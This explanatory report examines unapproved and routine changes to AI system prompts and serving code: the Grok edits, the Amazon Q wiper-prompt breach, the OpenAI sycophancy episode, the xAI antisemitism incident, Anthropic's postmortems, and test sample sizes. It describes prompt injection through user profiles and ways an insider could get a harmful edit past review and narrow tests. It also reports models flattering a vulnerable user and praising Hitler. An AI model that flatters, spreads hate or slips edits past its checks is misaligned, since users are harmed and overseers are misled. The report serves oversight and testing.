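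According to AWS, the code reached customers but a syntax error kept it from working. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail*, the entry in the US government's public database of software vulnerabilities, also describes it as "inert". The hacker claimed to have planted the defect on purpose, as a warning. Some specialists doubted that AWS could know that nobody was harmed. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* quotes the cloud consultant Corey Quinn, who pointed out that the prompt would have recorded its deletions only on the customer's own machine, where AWS could not look. But if the error stops every attempt, inspecting the code is enough to show that it harmed nobody. AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0, so anyone with a copy can confirm that it is the affected release and inspect the code themselves.

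Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the weakness in CodeBuild, and while investigating their report, AWS discovered that someone had already exploited it. Customers learned of the incident on 23 July, when 404 Media published its story. AWS published its bulletin about 11 hours later, almost five days after the corrected release. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) quotes the bulletin's first version, in which AWS described a modification that someone had "attempted". In the 25 July revision, AWS acknowledged that the code had been distributed.

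Accounts of when the attacker got in also conflict. SC Media dates the hacker's pull request to 13 July, while Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, quotes a claim of late June but found no trace of the account in the repository that month. AWS's bulletins give no date for the token's theft, so it is unknown how long the attacker held it. Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury asked AWS to publish the token's exact permissions and the pull request that captured it. He also asked what else AWS had asked GitHub to delete, because an abusive post by the attacker and a label used in the attack had disappeared from the repository. Zenity recovered traces of both from GH Archive, an independent project that copies public GitHub activity and that AWS did not control.

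### The three edits side by side

| | Grok, February 2025 | Grok, May 2025 | Amazon Q, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | xAI employee, unnamed | Unnamed; xAI implied an employee | Outsider with a misused token |
| Write path | Direct change to the live prompt; system not disclosed | Route around code review; not disclosed | Commit to the source repository, then automatic release |
| Missing or bypassed check | Nobody else confirmed the change | Existing review process circumvented | Token could write to the repository; release took in the commit automatically |
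| Who noticed | Users of X | Users of X and reporters | AWS, while following up outside researchers' report |
| Time to reversal | Six days at most; "immediately" after complaints | Less than a day | About 31.5 hours from release to fixed version |
| Public record | Users' screenshots, a co-founder's posts | Company statement; normal prompt published, edit withheld | Two bulletins, version hash, commits, independent archive |

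None of these companies has said that its own monitoring detected the unapproved edit first. The sample is not enough to conclude that internal monitoring doesn't work, because users and reporters are unlikely to notice an edit that an internal alarm catches within a minute, so the cases where monitoring succeeds are the least likely to become public.

The reversal times are not comparable either. AWS measures from its release of the bad version, while xAI's "immediately" is measured from when people complained. For the May edit, xAI supplied the start time, and the end time is whenever outsiders noticed that the replies had stopped. All three reversals were quick once somebody knew what to reverse. This fits the experience of the web companies, which can restore an old setting in seconds but can take hours to find the faulty one.

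Amazon's prompt was in version control, unlike the settings in many consoles and databases, but the malicious edit still reached the product. The repository stored the malicious commit and its misleading message, and the release system packaged both. Version control did let outsiders reconstruct the history to the second. For the Grok edits, outsiders have only a single time of day, 3:15 AM, and xAI is the only source for it.

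### What became of xAI's promises

In its May statement, xAI made three commitments:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could review every change;
- to add checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review";
- to set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, for bad answers that automated systems miss.

xAI's first commitment, to publish its prompts, is the easiest to verify, and the company kept it for a time. It immediately opened a repository called grok-prompts. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, however, xAI blamed prompt lines that Willison could not find anywhere in the published history. He attributed the gap to xAI copying prompts to the repository by hand and urged the company to automate the step. xAI did publish the corrections it made later that month. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System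 Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies and found that only xAI and Anthropic published the prompts of their leading products.

As of September 2026, xAI's GitHub page dated the last update of grok-prompts to 18 November 2025, although the company had updated three other repositories as recently as 10 September. xAI has probably stopped publishing its changes to Grok's prompts, since it would be unusual, though possible, for a live chatbot's prompts to go unchanged for almost ten months.

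Even a well-kept repository would not have solved the problem that prompted the promise, because nothing ties the published file to the prompt that xAI's servers load. An employee who secretly edits the live prompt has no reason to update the public copy, so readers would see the approved text while the bot followed another. Publication therefore mainly exposes changes that the company has approved and is willing to show. Users found the February rule by getting Grok to print the prompt it was running, which checks the live prompt, but unreliably.

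There is almost no public information about the second promise. xAI did not describe the new checks, and no outside audit of them has come to light. Two later disputes concern the company's attitude to review more broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued in June 2026, alleging that xAI had fired him in September 2025 for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders. Antipov (2026), in *Наказали за адекватность*, adds Kim's claim that the co-founder Jimmy Ba repeatedly rejected his proposals, even though Musk expected safety checks and clear procedures. These are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and they do not concern prompt review.

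The other dispute is about Grokipedia, xAI's machine-written encyclopedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that Grokipedia had stopped processing edits without an announcement. An encyclopedia's edit queue is a different system from a prompt's approval gate, so the case is relevant only because it shows that a review process at xAI can lapse without the company telling the public.

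The round-the-clock monitoring team that xAI promised is just as hard to observe. xAI wrote in July 2025 that it was "actively monitoring" Grok after changing its prompts, which suggests somebody was watching. However, Antipov cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated about 23,000 sexualised images of children over 11 days in December 2025 and January 2026. xAI restricted the image generator in January after regulators reacted. A team working at all hours should have noticed so many images, but the promise referred to Grok's "answers" and may not have covered images. The team may also have seen the problem and lacked the authority to switch the feature off. The estimate is evidence against the effectiveness of xAI's monitoring as a whole, but it doesn't show whether the promised team existed.

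### Later cases, and edits that nobody noticed

Grok posted false and abusive claims about Musk in August 2026, but this time nobody at xAI seems to have edited its instructions. IBTimes UK's report of 15 August 2026 attributes the posts to users who had put instructions in their own X profiles. Its *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) gives the subsequent explanation, prompt injection, which means planting text where a model will read it and follow it as a command. The weakness was partly known by December 2024, when Willison relayed a security researcher's finding that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, all of which a user can influence. A review of employees' edits would not catch this, because users can change the text inserted into the approved template without changing the template itself.

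The break-in at McKinsey was a different kind of near miss. The prompts for the company's assistant were reportedly writable, so an unapproved edit was possible, but this doesn't establish that anyone made one. Counting such openings as incidents would inflate the number of cases, but leaving them out assumes that a company would know if someone had used one.

That assumption is doubtful, because each of the three edits had something that gave it away. The May instruction caused off-topic replies in conversations about baseball. The February rule was less obvious, but Grok recited it on request, and it protected the company's owner, a subject users were already probing. Amazon's attacker said the aim was to see whether AWS would "publicly own up to their bad security", and went to the press. Someone who wanted an edit to last would avoid these signs. They might change how a model describes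 one company's product, only when users ask about it, in a service that doesn't reveal its prompt. Such an edit would produce no off-topic replies and could be removed before anyone looked for it.

The three cases show that unapproved edits happen, including at a company that had a review process, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of unapproved edits and the total number of prompt edits, and neither xAI nor AWS has published either figure. A company could count its unapproved edits only if it regularly compared its live settings with its approved versions and kept a log that the editors could not alter. Otherwise its staff, much like the users of X, would learn of an edit when the model did something strange.

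## Case reports of routine changes that went wrong

A company can also harm its users with a change that it approved. Between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and xAI each released an ordinary update that made a model behave badly, and Anthropic twice released a series of such updates. All three companies then published postmortems, which are written accounts of an incident and its causes. Each company chose what to leave out of its own account, and the evidence doesn't cover companies that publish no postmortems. The accounts are still useful because they give dates and causes that outsiders could not have worked out alone.

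### OpenAI, April 2025: a flattering model

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, a fault known as sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT praised the user for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

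The fault was in the model's weights. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', and the people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the positive results and launched it. No test that could block the release measured sycophancy, and the A/B test was unlikely to reveal it because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which had probably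 helped cause the sycophancy in training.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes chief executive Sam Altman's post that day promising fixes, "some today and some this week". Late that night OpenAI edited the system prompt, a change it said mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

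Prompts are useful in an emergency because a new one can take effect almost at once, whereas restoring a model means replacing very large files on many machines while people are using them. But with the new prompt in place, the model still had the weights that made it flatter users. OpenAI published no measurement of how much the edit helped. It can't have had long to test the new wording, which was a reasonable risk for an edit that had to work only until the rollback finished.

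The quick fix also misled people about the cause. A user had extracted the prompt before and after the edit, and Willison (2025) compared the two. The old text told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new text told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written that the system message used at launch had unintended effects, so Willison at first blamed the "vibe" line. OpenAI later confirmed that the line wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it was much older than the update. Three months later, Georgetown Law's brief still listed McLaughlin's remark among its evidence for how the model became sycophantic. A prompt edit can suppress a fault that the prompt did not cause. With a dated public history of the prompt, anyone could have checked within minutes how old the line was.

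A stopgap in a prompt can also stay there much longer than a weekend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins habitually. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to train a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward scored answers with creature words higher. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions. Someone who later removed that instruction without knowing its purpose could bring them back. Mentions of goblins are harmless, but another instruction might be suppressing something worse, which is a good reason for a change log to record why each line exists.

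A more complete log would have saved OpenAI little time in April 2025, because the company had made one large release, knew exactly when, and recognised the problem within about two days. Only testing for flattery, or giving more weight to the testers' doubts, would have stopped the release. A log would help more in establishing who authorised the update, which Georgetown Law's brief leaves open. If it recorded the testers' objections next to the approval, an investigator could see what the approver knew.

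OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception or flaws in personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, sometimes offer volunteers an early "alpha" version, and announce even subtle updates. Georgetown Law's brief noted in July 2025 that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and not arranged independent verification.

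### xAI, July 2025: retired instructions in a live prompt

At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code "upstream" of the Grok bot on X, meaning code that runs before the model receives a post. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's explanation that the update brought in deprecated instructions (ones retired but not deleted). They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and they told it to follow the tone of the post it was answering and reply "just like a human". The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI turned the bot off.

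xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and looked for their cause with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. It concluded that the instructions on tone and engagement had led Grok to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech.

A reviewer who read only the prompt file would have missed this. Suppose the approved file contains text A, and old code adds text B to the prompt only under a condition that has been false for months. An engineer then changes the code for another reason, the condition becomes true, and the model receives both A and B. The prompt file's reviewer has no change to review. The code reviewer sees the new condition but not the words of B, because review tools highlight only changed lines. xAI has not published the code, so its fault may have differed in detail.

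Prompts made of many pieces are common. Piebald, a developer tools company, extracts the prompts from each release of Anthropic's Claude Code. In April 2026 it counted more than 110 pieces of text, many of which the program includes only under certain conditions. A list of approved prompts would quickly become unmanageable, since just 20 optional pieces can form 2²⁰, or more than a million, combinations. A company could instead approve each piece separately and have the server log the hash of every piece it uses. With such a log, xAI could have detected unapproved text in the first request after the update.

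This may also explain why Willison could not find in xAI's published prompts the lines that the company blamed. Those lines may have been in program code rather than the prompt file.

The published prompt had also changed, which made the cause harder to identify. PolitiFact dates that edit to the weekend of 4 July and Fortune (2025) to Monday 7 July. The edit instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. Several observers connected this edit with the antisemitic posts, while xAI blamed the retired instructions. Both may have contributed, and no outsider could repeat xAI's ablations on the system as it was that day.

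The historian Angus Johnston disputed xAI's account, rejecting the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into posting offensive content, according to a TechCrunch report on the site of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Engadget also reports that Grok made some of its Nazi references unprompted, which is hard to explain if the bot was only copying users' tone. Even so, xAI's explanation is fairly specific, since it gives a time, a mechanism and the lines responsible. For the unauthorised edit in May, the company gave a time but did not publish the text or explain how the editor had got round its review process.

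Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. She wrote that the company had not changed the model's parameters and that the fault was only in the layer connecting the bot to X. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers from both parties had already asked which checks xAI had introduced since May, when it promised that nobody could modify Grok's prompts without review. A rule about editing prompts may not cover a code update that changes the prompt as a side effect. According to Jewish Insider, Lim promised more testing before releases. xAI also said it had deleted the old code and restructured the system, but it did not say whether it now checks the assembled prompt.

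Logging could have helped more in this case than in the other three. A record of the text that reached the model would have identified the lines and the hour they appeared, and an automatic comparison could have raised an alarm overnight. If xAI had added the same lines on purpose, testing would have been essential, because their wording alone does not make it obvious that Grok would end up praising Hitler.

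### Anthropic, August and September 2025: three server faults

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. Some suspected that the company was lowering quality at busy times to save money. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, denies this and attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models; the prompts had not changed.

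The first bug was in routing. From 5 August, the service sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The share rose after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server during the incident. The bug affected customers on other companies' clouds much less. The share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and was less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

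The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Even if only a small share of requests was misrouted overall, one person could get several bad answers in a row while a colleague got none. This helps explain why users disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and syntax errors appeared in code. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic has not published the share of requests affected.

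The third bug was in the step that picks the next token. Anthropic's servers apply a top-p threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, which requires finding the most probable tokens first. Sorting all the tokens is slow when a model runs across dozens of chips, so the servers used approximate top-k, which finds the k most probable tokens faster but may make mistakes among the least likely ones. A hidden fault in the TPU compiler sometimes caused this method to drop the most probable token.

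For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the first disappears, the other two add up to 0.33. Dividing each by that sum gives about 0.73 and 0.27, so the service picks the second most likely token nearly three times out of four and can never pick the most likely one.

An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits, so different parts of the program could rank different tokens first. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for tokens that went missing when the temperature was zero. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code, believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. They knew why it had been added but not that it was also masking a second fault, so a written explanation of its purpose would not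 have prevented the mistake.

Anthropic took weeks to resolve the problem. On 9 September, it described two bugs on its status page, in a running report titled *Model output quality* (2025), and said it was still investigating. McAllister's account of three bugs came out on 17 September, six weeks after the first one appeared. The evaluations had not detected the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The token-selection bug also came and went depending on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on.

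Failures that produce error messages are far easier to find. In January 2026 a mismatch in the configuration of Anthropic's servers overloaded some of them, and users of Claude Opus 4.5 saw more errors for about two hours in total. Anthropic published the cause in *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) on the day it closed the incident. In the August incident, the servers had kept returning answers, so engineers had no error messages to alert them.

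A log would have helped most with the routing bug. McAllister writes that Anthropic had no clear way of connecting users' reports with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change. With a single searchable list of changes, engineers could have started with that day's entries. But at a company that makes thousands of changes a day, a date alone leaves too many candidates, so each entry would also need to record which models and how much traffic the change affected. Anthropic's own accounts differ by a day on when the token-selection bug began, perhaps only because of time zones, and a log should settle that date too.

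Finding the other two bugs depended more on tests. A simple check for foreign characters could have caught the second, and Anthropic has since added one to its release process. Catching the third required a test that compared the shortcut's results with an exact calculation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time. He objected that Anthropic's remedies relied mostly on more evaluations of the whole model. His criticism is fair for the third bug, because a test of the selection step alone does not depend on how well the model recovers from a bad token. Unit tests might have missed the routing bug, however, because each server could have passed its own tests while receiving the wrong requests.

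Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and to run them continuously on production systems. It also promised tools for investigating complaints faster while protecting users' privacy. It switched to exact top-k despite a small loss of speed.

### Anthropic, March and April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Six months later, Claude Code users were complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline in quality to three changes in the product around the model. Two were deliberate changes to settings, and the third was a bug in new code. The table shows when each was live.

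| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Caching bug | Length limits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Live | | |
| 26 March to 6 April | Live | Live | |
| 7 to 9 April | Reverted 7 April | Live | |
| 10 to 15 April | | Fixed 10 April | |
| 16 to 19 April | | | Live |
| 20 April | | | Reverted |

Only the first two changes overlapped, for 12 days, and the length limits arrived six days after the caching fix. Each change also affected a different set of users. The lower default affected only users who had not chosen an effort level, and the caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Those two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while the length limits also affected the new Opus 4.7. Some users therefore saw a decline in March, some in April, and some not at all. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish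 the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

Overlapping faults are harder to diagnose because complaints continue after one of them is fixed. Anthropic restored the old effort level on 7 April, but the assistant remained forgetful in resumed sessions for three more days. An engineer who saw those complaints could not easily tell whether the repair had failed or there was a second fault. The third change was released on 16 April, the same day as a new model. Anthropic's release notes for that day also list a new effort level and wider access to an automatic mode, so anyone who noticed a difference had several possible causes to consider.

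The effort change was a misjudgement about what users wanted. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and the company told users about the change in the product. When users complained, it made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default. Neither the tests nor a log recording the trade-off could have shown whether users would prefer speed or intelligence, but a trial with some of them might have.

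The caching bug came from a change meant to make old sessions quicker and cheaper to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can use it in later steps. The change was supposed to delete old reasoning only once, when a user returned after an hour or more. A coding mistake made the program delete it on every subsequent turn, keeping only the latest block. As the session continued, the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself and use tools oddly, and Anthropic believes the bug also made them reach their usage limits sooner.

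The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, and everyday use by staff. These checks missed the bug partly because it appeared only in sessions that had gone stale. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, which changed how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. With a complete record of the experiments running in each version, the engineers could have seen how their own copies differed from the public one. But catching the bug before release would have required testing a session left idle for an hour.

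Automated review might have helped as well. Anthropic later ran its own review tool on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew there was a bug when it ran the experiment, and it did not report the tool's false-alarm rate.

The third change was an instruction to be less wordy. It told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline from the previous version. Engineers ran a wider set of evaluations only during the investigation, when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction in its next release. A drop that size is hard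 to detect without a large test. A log would have identified the new line as a possible cause, but engineers needed the right evaluation to detect the harm.

Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples also helped to narrow the search. One outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found, InfoQ reports, that the model had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for the causes that Anthropic identified, though the postmortem does not confirm every claim in her audit. Her figures are valuable mainly because they don't depend on Anthropic's own account.

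Many customers had stopped trusting that account by then. Fortune (2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. One Hacker News commenter suspected that the company was really deleting old reasoning to save money. Anthropic's explanation partly supports this, since it mentions lower costs for users as well as shorter waits. If the company had logged its reasons when it approved the change, an auditor could compare them with the reasons it published later.

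Anthropic announced new controls, several of them specifically for prompts:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.
- It will continue to remove lines one at a time to measure the effect of each.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- It has told its own coding assistant, through the instruction file the assistant reads, to restrict changes meant for one model to that model.
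- Any change that might make the model less capable will get a wider set of evaluations, a gradual rollout, and a soak period, during which the change runs for a while before the company relies on it.

Anthropic also said more of its staff would use exactly the same build as the public. The broader evaluations would probably have caught the length limits, because one of them did as soon as Anthropic ran it. They might still have missed the caching bug, unless they included long sessions with a break in the middle.

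The company will also have to repeat these tests for each new model. Later in 2026 it cut 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its Fable 5 models, and The Decoder quotes Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic as saying that these models "want a smaller system prompt". Instructions that helped earlier models had begun to constrain the newer ones. Removing one line at a time shows what each line does with the rest of the prompt in place, so the results may not hold after a cut that large.

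Even the end date of the length limits is open to dispute. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the limits. The user's post quotes the phrase "short and concise", which does not appear in the length limits. Piebald's list for 17 April includes a separate instruction asking for short, concise responses, so the user may well have mistaken that instruction for the limits. Outsiders can investigate this only because Claude Code's prompts come inside a program that users download, and they cannot extract a prompt from Anthropic's servers in the same way.

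An insider who wanted to make the model worse at programming could also propose a line much like the length limits, without breaking any rule, and give shorter answers as its purpose. Reviewers would have no obvious reason to object, and a narrow set of tests could run for weeks without a warning. The log would contain the employee's real name, a genuine approval and a sensible explanation. An investigator could learn from it who proposed the line, but not whether they intended the harm.

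## Experiments on small edits and on the tests meant to catch them

Overlapping changes made Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 hard to trace. In an experiment, researchers can keep the weights fixed, change one setting, and run the same tasks before and after. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with small open-weight models.

### Changes of wording and position

The most realistic of these experiments used edits that developers had made themselves. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tested two revisions of the instructions for mini-SWE-agent, a simple programming assistant, by running the old and new versions on 500 real software bugs with the model Devstral Small 2 at temperature 0. One edit mainly renamed the command for submitting finished work and told the model that it could do nothing more after submitting. The share of bugs fixed fell from 56.4% to 50.6%.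 The other edit dropped some strict formatting rules and had the model issue commands as tool calls, and the share rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. This second edit went well beyond rewording, because it changed how the model communicated with the program around it.

Prompt advice that sounds harmless can also make a model perform worse. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five versions of a prompt on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 30 cases for each of three tasks. When Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, Qwen's score for answering from supplied documents with proper citations fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about the output format, however, helped both models extract data. A program expanded a smaller handwritten set into the 30 cases, so they are less independent than 30 separate questions and the true size of the fall is uncertain.

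Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, studied where an instruction appears. They told six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google who the audience was, such as a Christian or a union leader, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Each model then described 50 demographic groups, and a classifier scored how negative each description was. For a described group j, the measure of bias is the range of scores across audiences:

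Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the negativity score, from 0 to 1, of the description of group j written for audience i. If a model describes centrists equally negatively to everyone, its range for centrists is zero. Averaged over all the groups, the range was 0.335 wider for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the audience was in the system prompt, and almost unchanged for GPT-4o-mini. The models also ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including organ transplants, and their rankings depended partly on where the audience appeared.

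Some of the gap may come from wording rather than position, because the system prompt also included an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message did not. The experiment is still good evidence that a line or two in a system prompt can slant a model's answers about many groups of people, which is what an insider with a political aim would want.

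Other rewordings have only modest effects, as when *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems with five paraphrases of a system prompt. The wording of a test can also change its result. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how far a user's assertive phrasing sways models and found an effect of 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 percentage points, depending on which of three templates carried the question. To account for this, *The Wording Effect* (2026) scores models on several rewordings of each question and reports the worst and best accuracy next to the usual figure.

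### Changes to sampling

Raising the temperature makes a model's decisions, including refusals, less consistent. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this by sending the same requests repeatedly to models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Refusal decisions flipped between runs 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1. A single answer matched the verdict from many answers 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1.

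Someone could therefore weaken a safeguard somewhat by changing the temperature, without touching the prompt or the classifier, and a test that sends each request once might miss this. The study recommends at least three answers per request. Operators can't change the temperature on models that reject the setting, such as Claude Fable 5.1, though the supplier presumably still can. Larger models may also be steadier than those studied.

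### How many tasks a test needs

Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to check whether it broke anything that used to work. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, argued that regression testing needs rethinking for language models, because their answers vary from run to run and often have no single correct form. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) makes the common proposal of keeping a frozen set of cases and rerunning it whenever the prompt or model changes. The set has to be large enough to distinguish a decline caused by the change from random variation.

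Suppose the live prompt passes 70% of tasks and a team fears that a new one passes only 67%. The team accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the two are equally good, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the drop if it is real (a power of 80%). If each version runs on its own random sample of tasks, the number of tasks needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

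The pass rates are p₁ and p₂, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% significance level and 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.21 + 0.2211 = 0.4311, and the drop squared is 0.0009. This gives an n of about 3,760.

Running the same tasks on both versions is much cheaper, because a hard task is hard for both. The size of the test then depends on D, the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results:

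n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [D − (p₁ − p₂)²] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the old and new prompts give different results on one task in ten, D is 0.1 and n is about 860. About 56 of those tasks would pass only with the old prompt and about 30 only with the new one.

Some of those differences would occur even without an edit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. If such noise raises D to 0.2, the test needs about 1,740 tasks.

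Accounting for shared tasks can also change whether the effect of renaming the submission command is statistically significant. The old prompt fixed 282 bugs and the new one fixed 253. If these are treated as two separate samples of 500, the difference falls just short of significance at the 5% level. Because both prompts were tested on the same bugs, the drop is significant unless about 220 or more bugs were fixed under only one of the two prompts.

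A team that tests every prompt edit on 860 tasks needs 860 new answers each time, provided it has kept the old results. This is practical when a program can score short answers, but much less so when each task is a long programming job or needs a human judge. Commey suggests 50 to 200 cases for a set that runs on every change. With 200 shared tasks and D at 0.1, a team can reliably detect only drops of about six points or more. It would usually miss a drop as small as the 3% one that Anthropic eventually found by removing prompt lines one at a time.

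Frequent testing brings two further problems. About one harmless edit in 20 will show a significant difference by chance, and half of those will look like improvements. Small losses can also add up unnoticed, since detecting a one-point drop takes about 7,800 shared tasks even when D is 0.1. Ten edits that each lower the score by one point could all pass. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the total loss and make it harder to hide a harmful edit by splitting it into pieces that look harmless.

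A gate can also be too strict for its sample size. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) built an approval gate for prompts that sort support tickets, then tested it on deliberately damaged prompts. Removing the main safety rules cut the share of answers that obeyed policy by 97 points on one set of 60 tickets and 93 on another, and the gate blocked the change in both cases. It also blocked a prompt whose scores had fallen by only two or three points, which is one or two tickets. A gate that sensitive would stop many good edits, and engineers might start dismissing its warnings, as Meta's engineers did with noisy health signals.

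The number of edits a gate blocks is weak evidence of how well it works. A companion study, *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), reports that a gate approved 36 of 38 evaluation runs over four weeks and flagged two for rollback. To judge the gate, one would need to know how many of the 36 caused problems later.

### Why a narrow edit can pass a broad test

Suppose an edit makes every answer on one subject wrong, and that subject accounts for 5 of the 1,000 tasks in a test. The overall pass rate falls by at most half a point, which is too little for a test of that size to detect reliably. A rarer subject may not be in the test at all. If one question in 10,000 concerns it, a test of 860 tasks drawn at random from real traffic has a 92% chance of including no questions about it.

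Dividing the results into groups helps reveal some of the declines that an overall success rate hides. Muse and colleagues sorted their 500 bugs into 60 groups of related bugs. After the edit that raised the overall success rate by nearly 25 points, 12 groups did worse than before. But the groups averaged about eight bugs each, and a group counted as worse if even one more of its bugs went unfixed, so some of the 12 declines may be due to chance.

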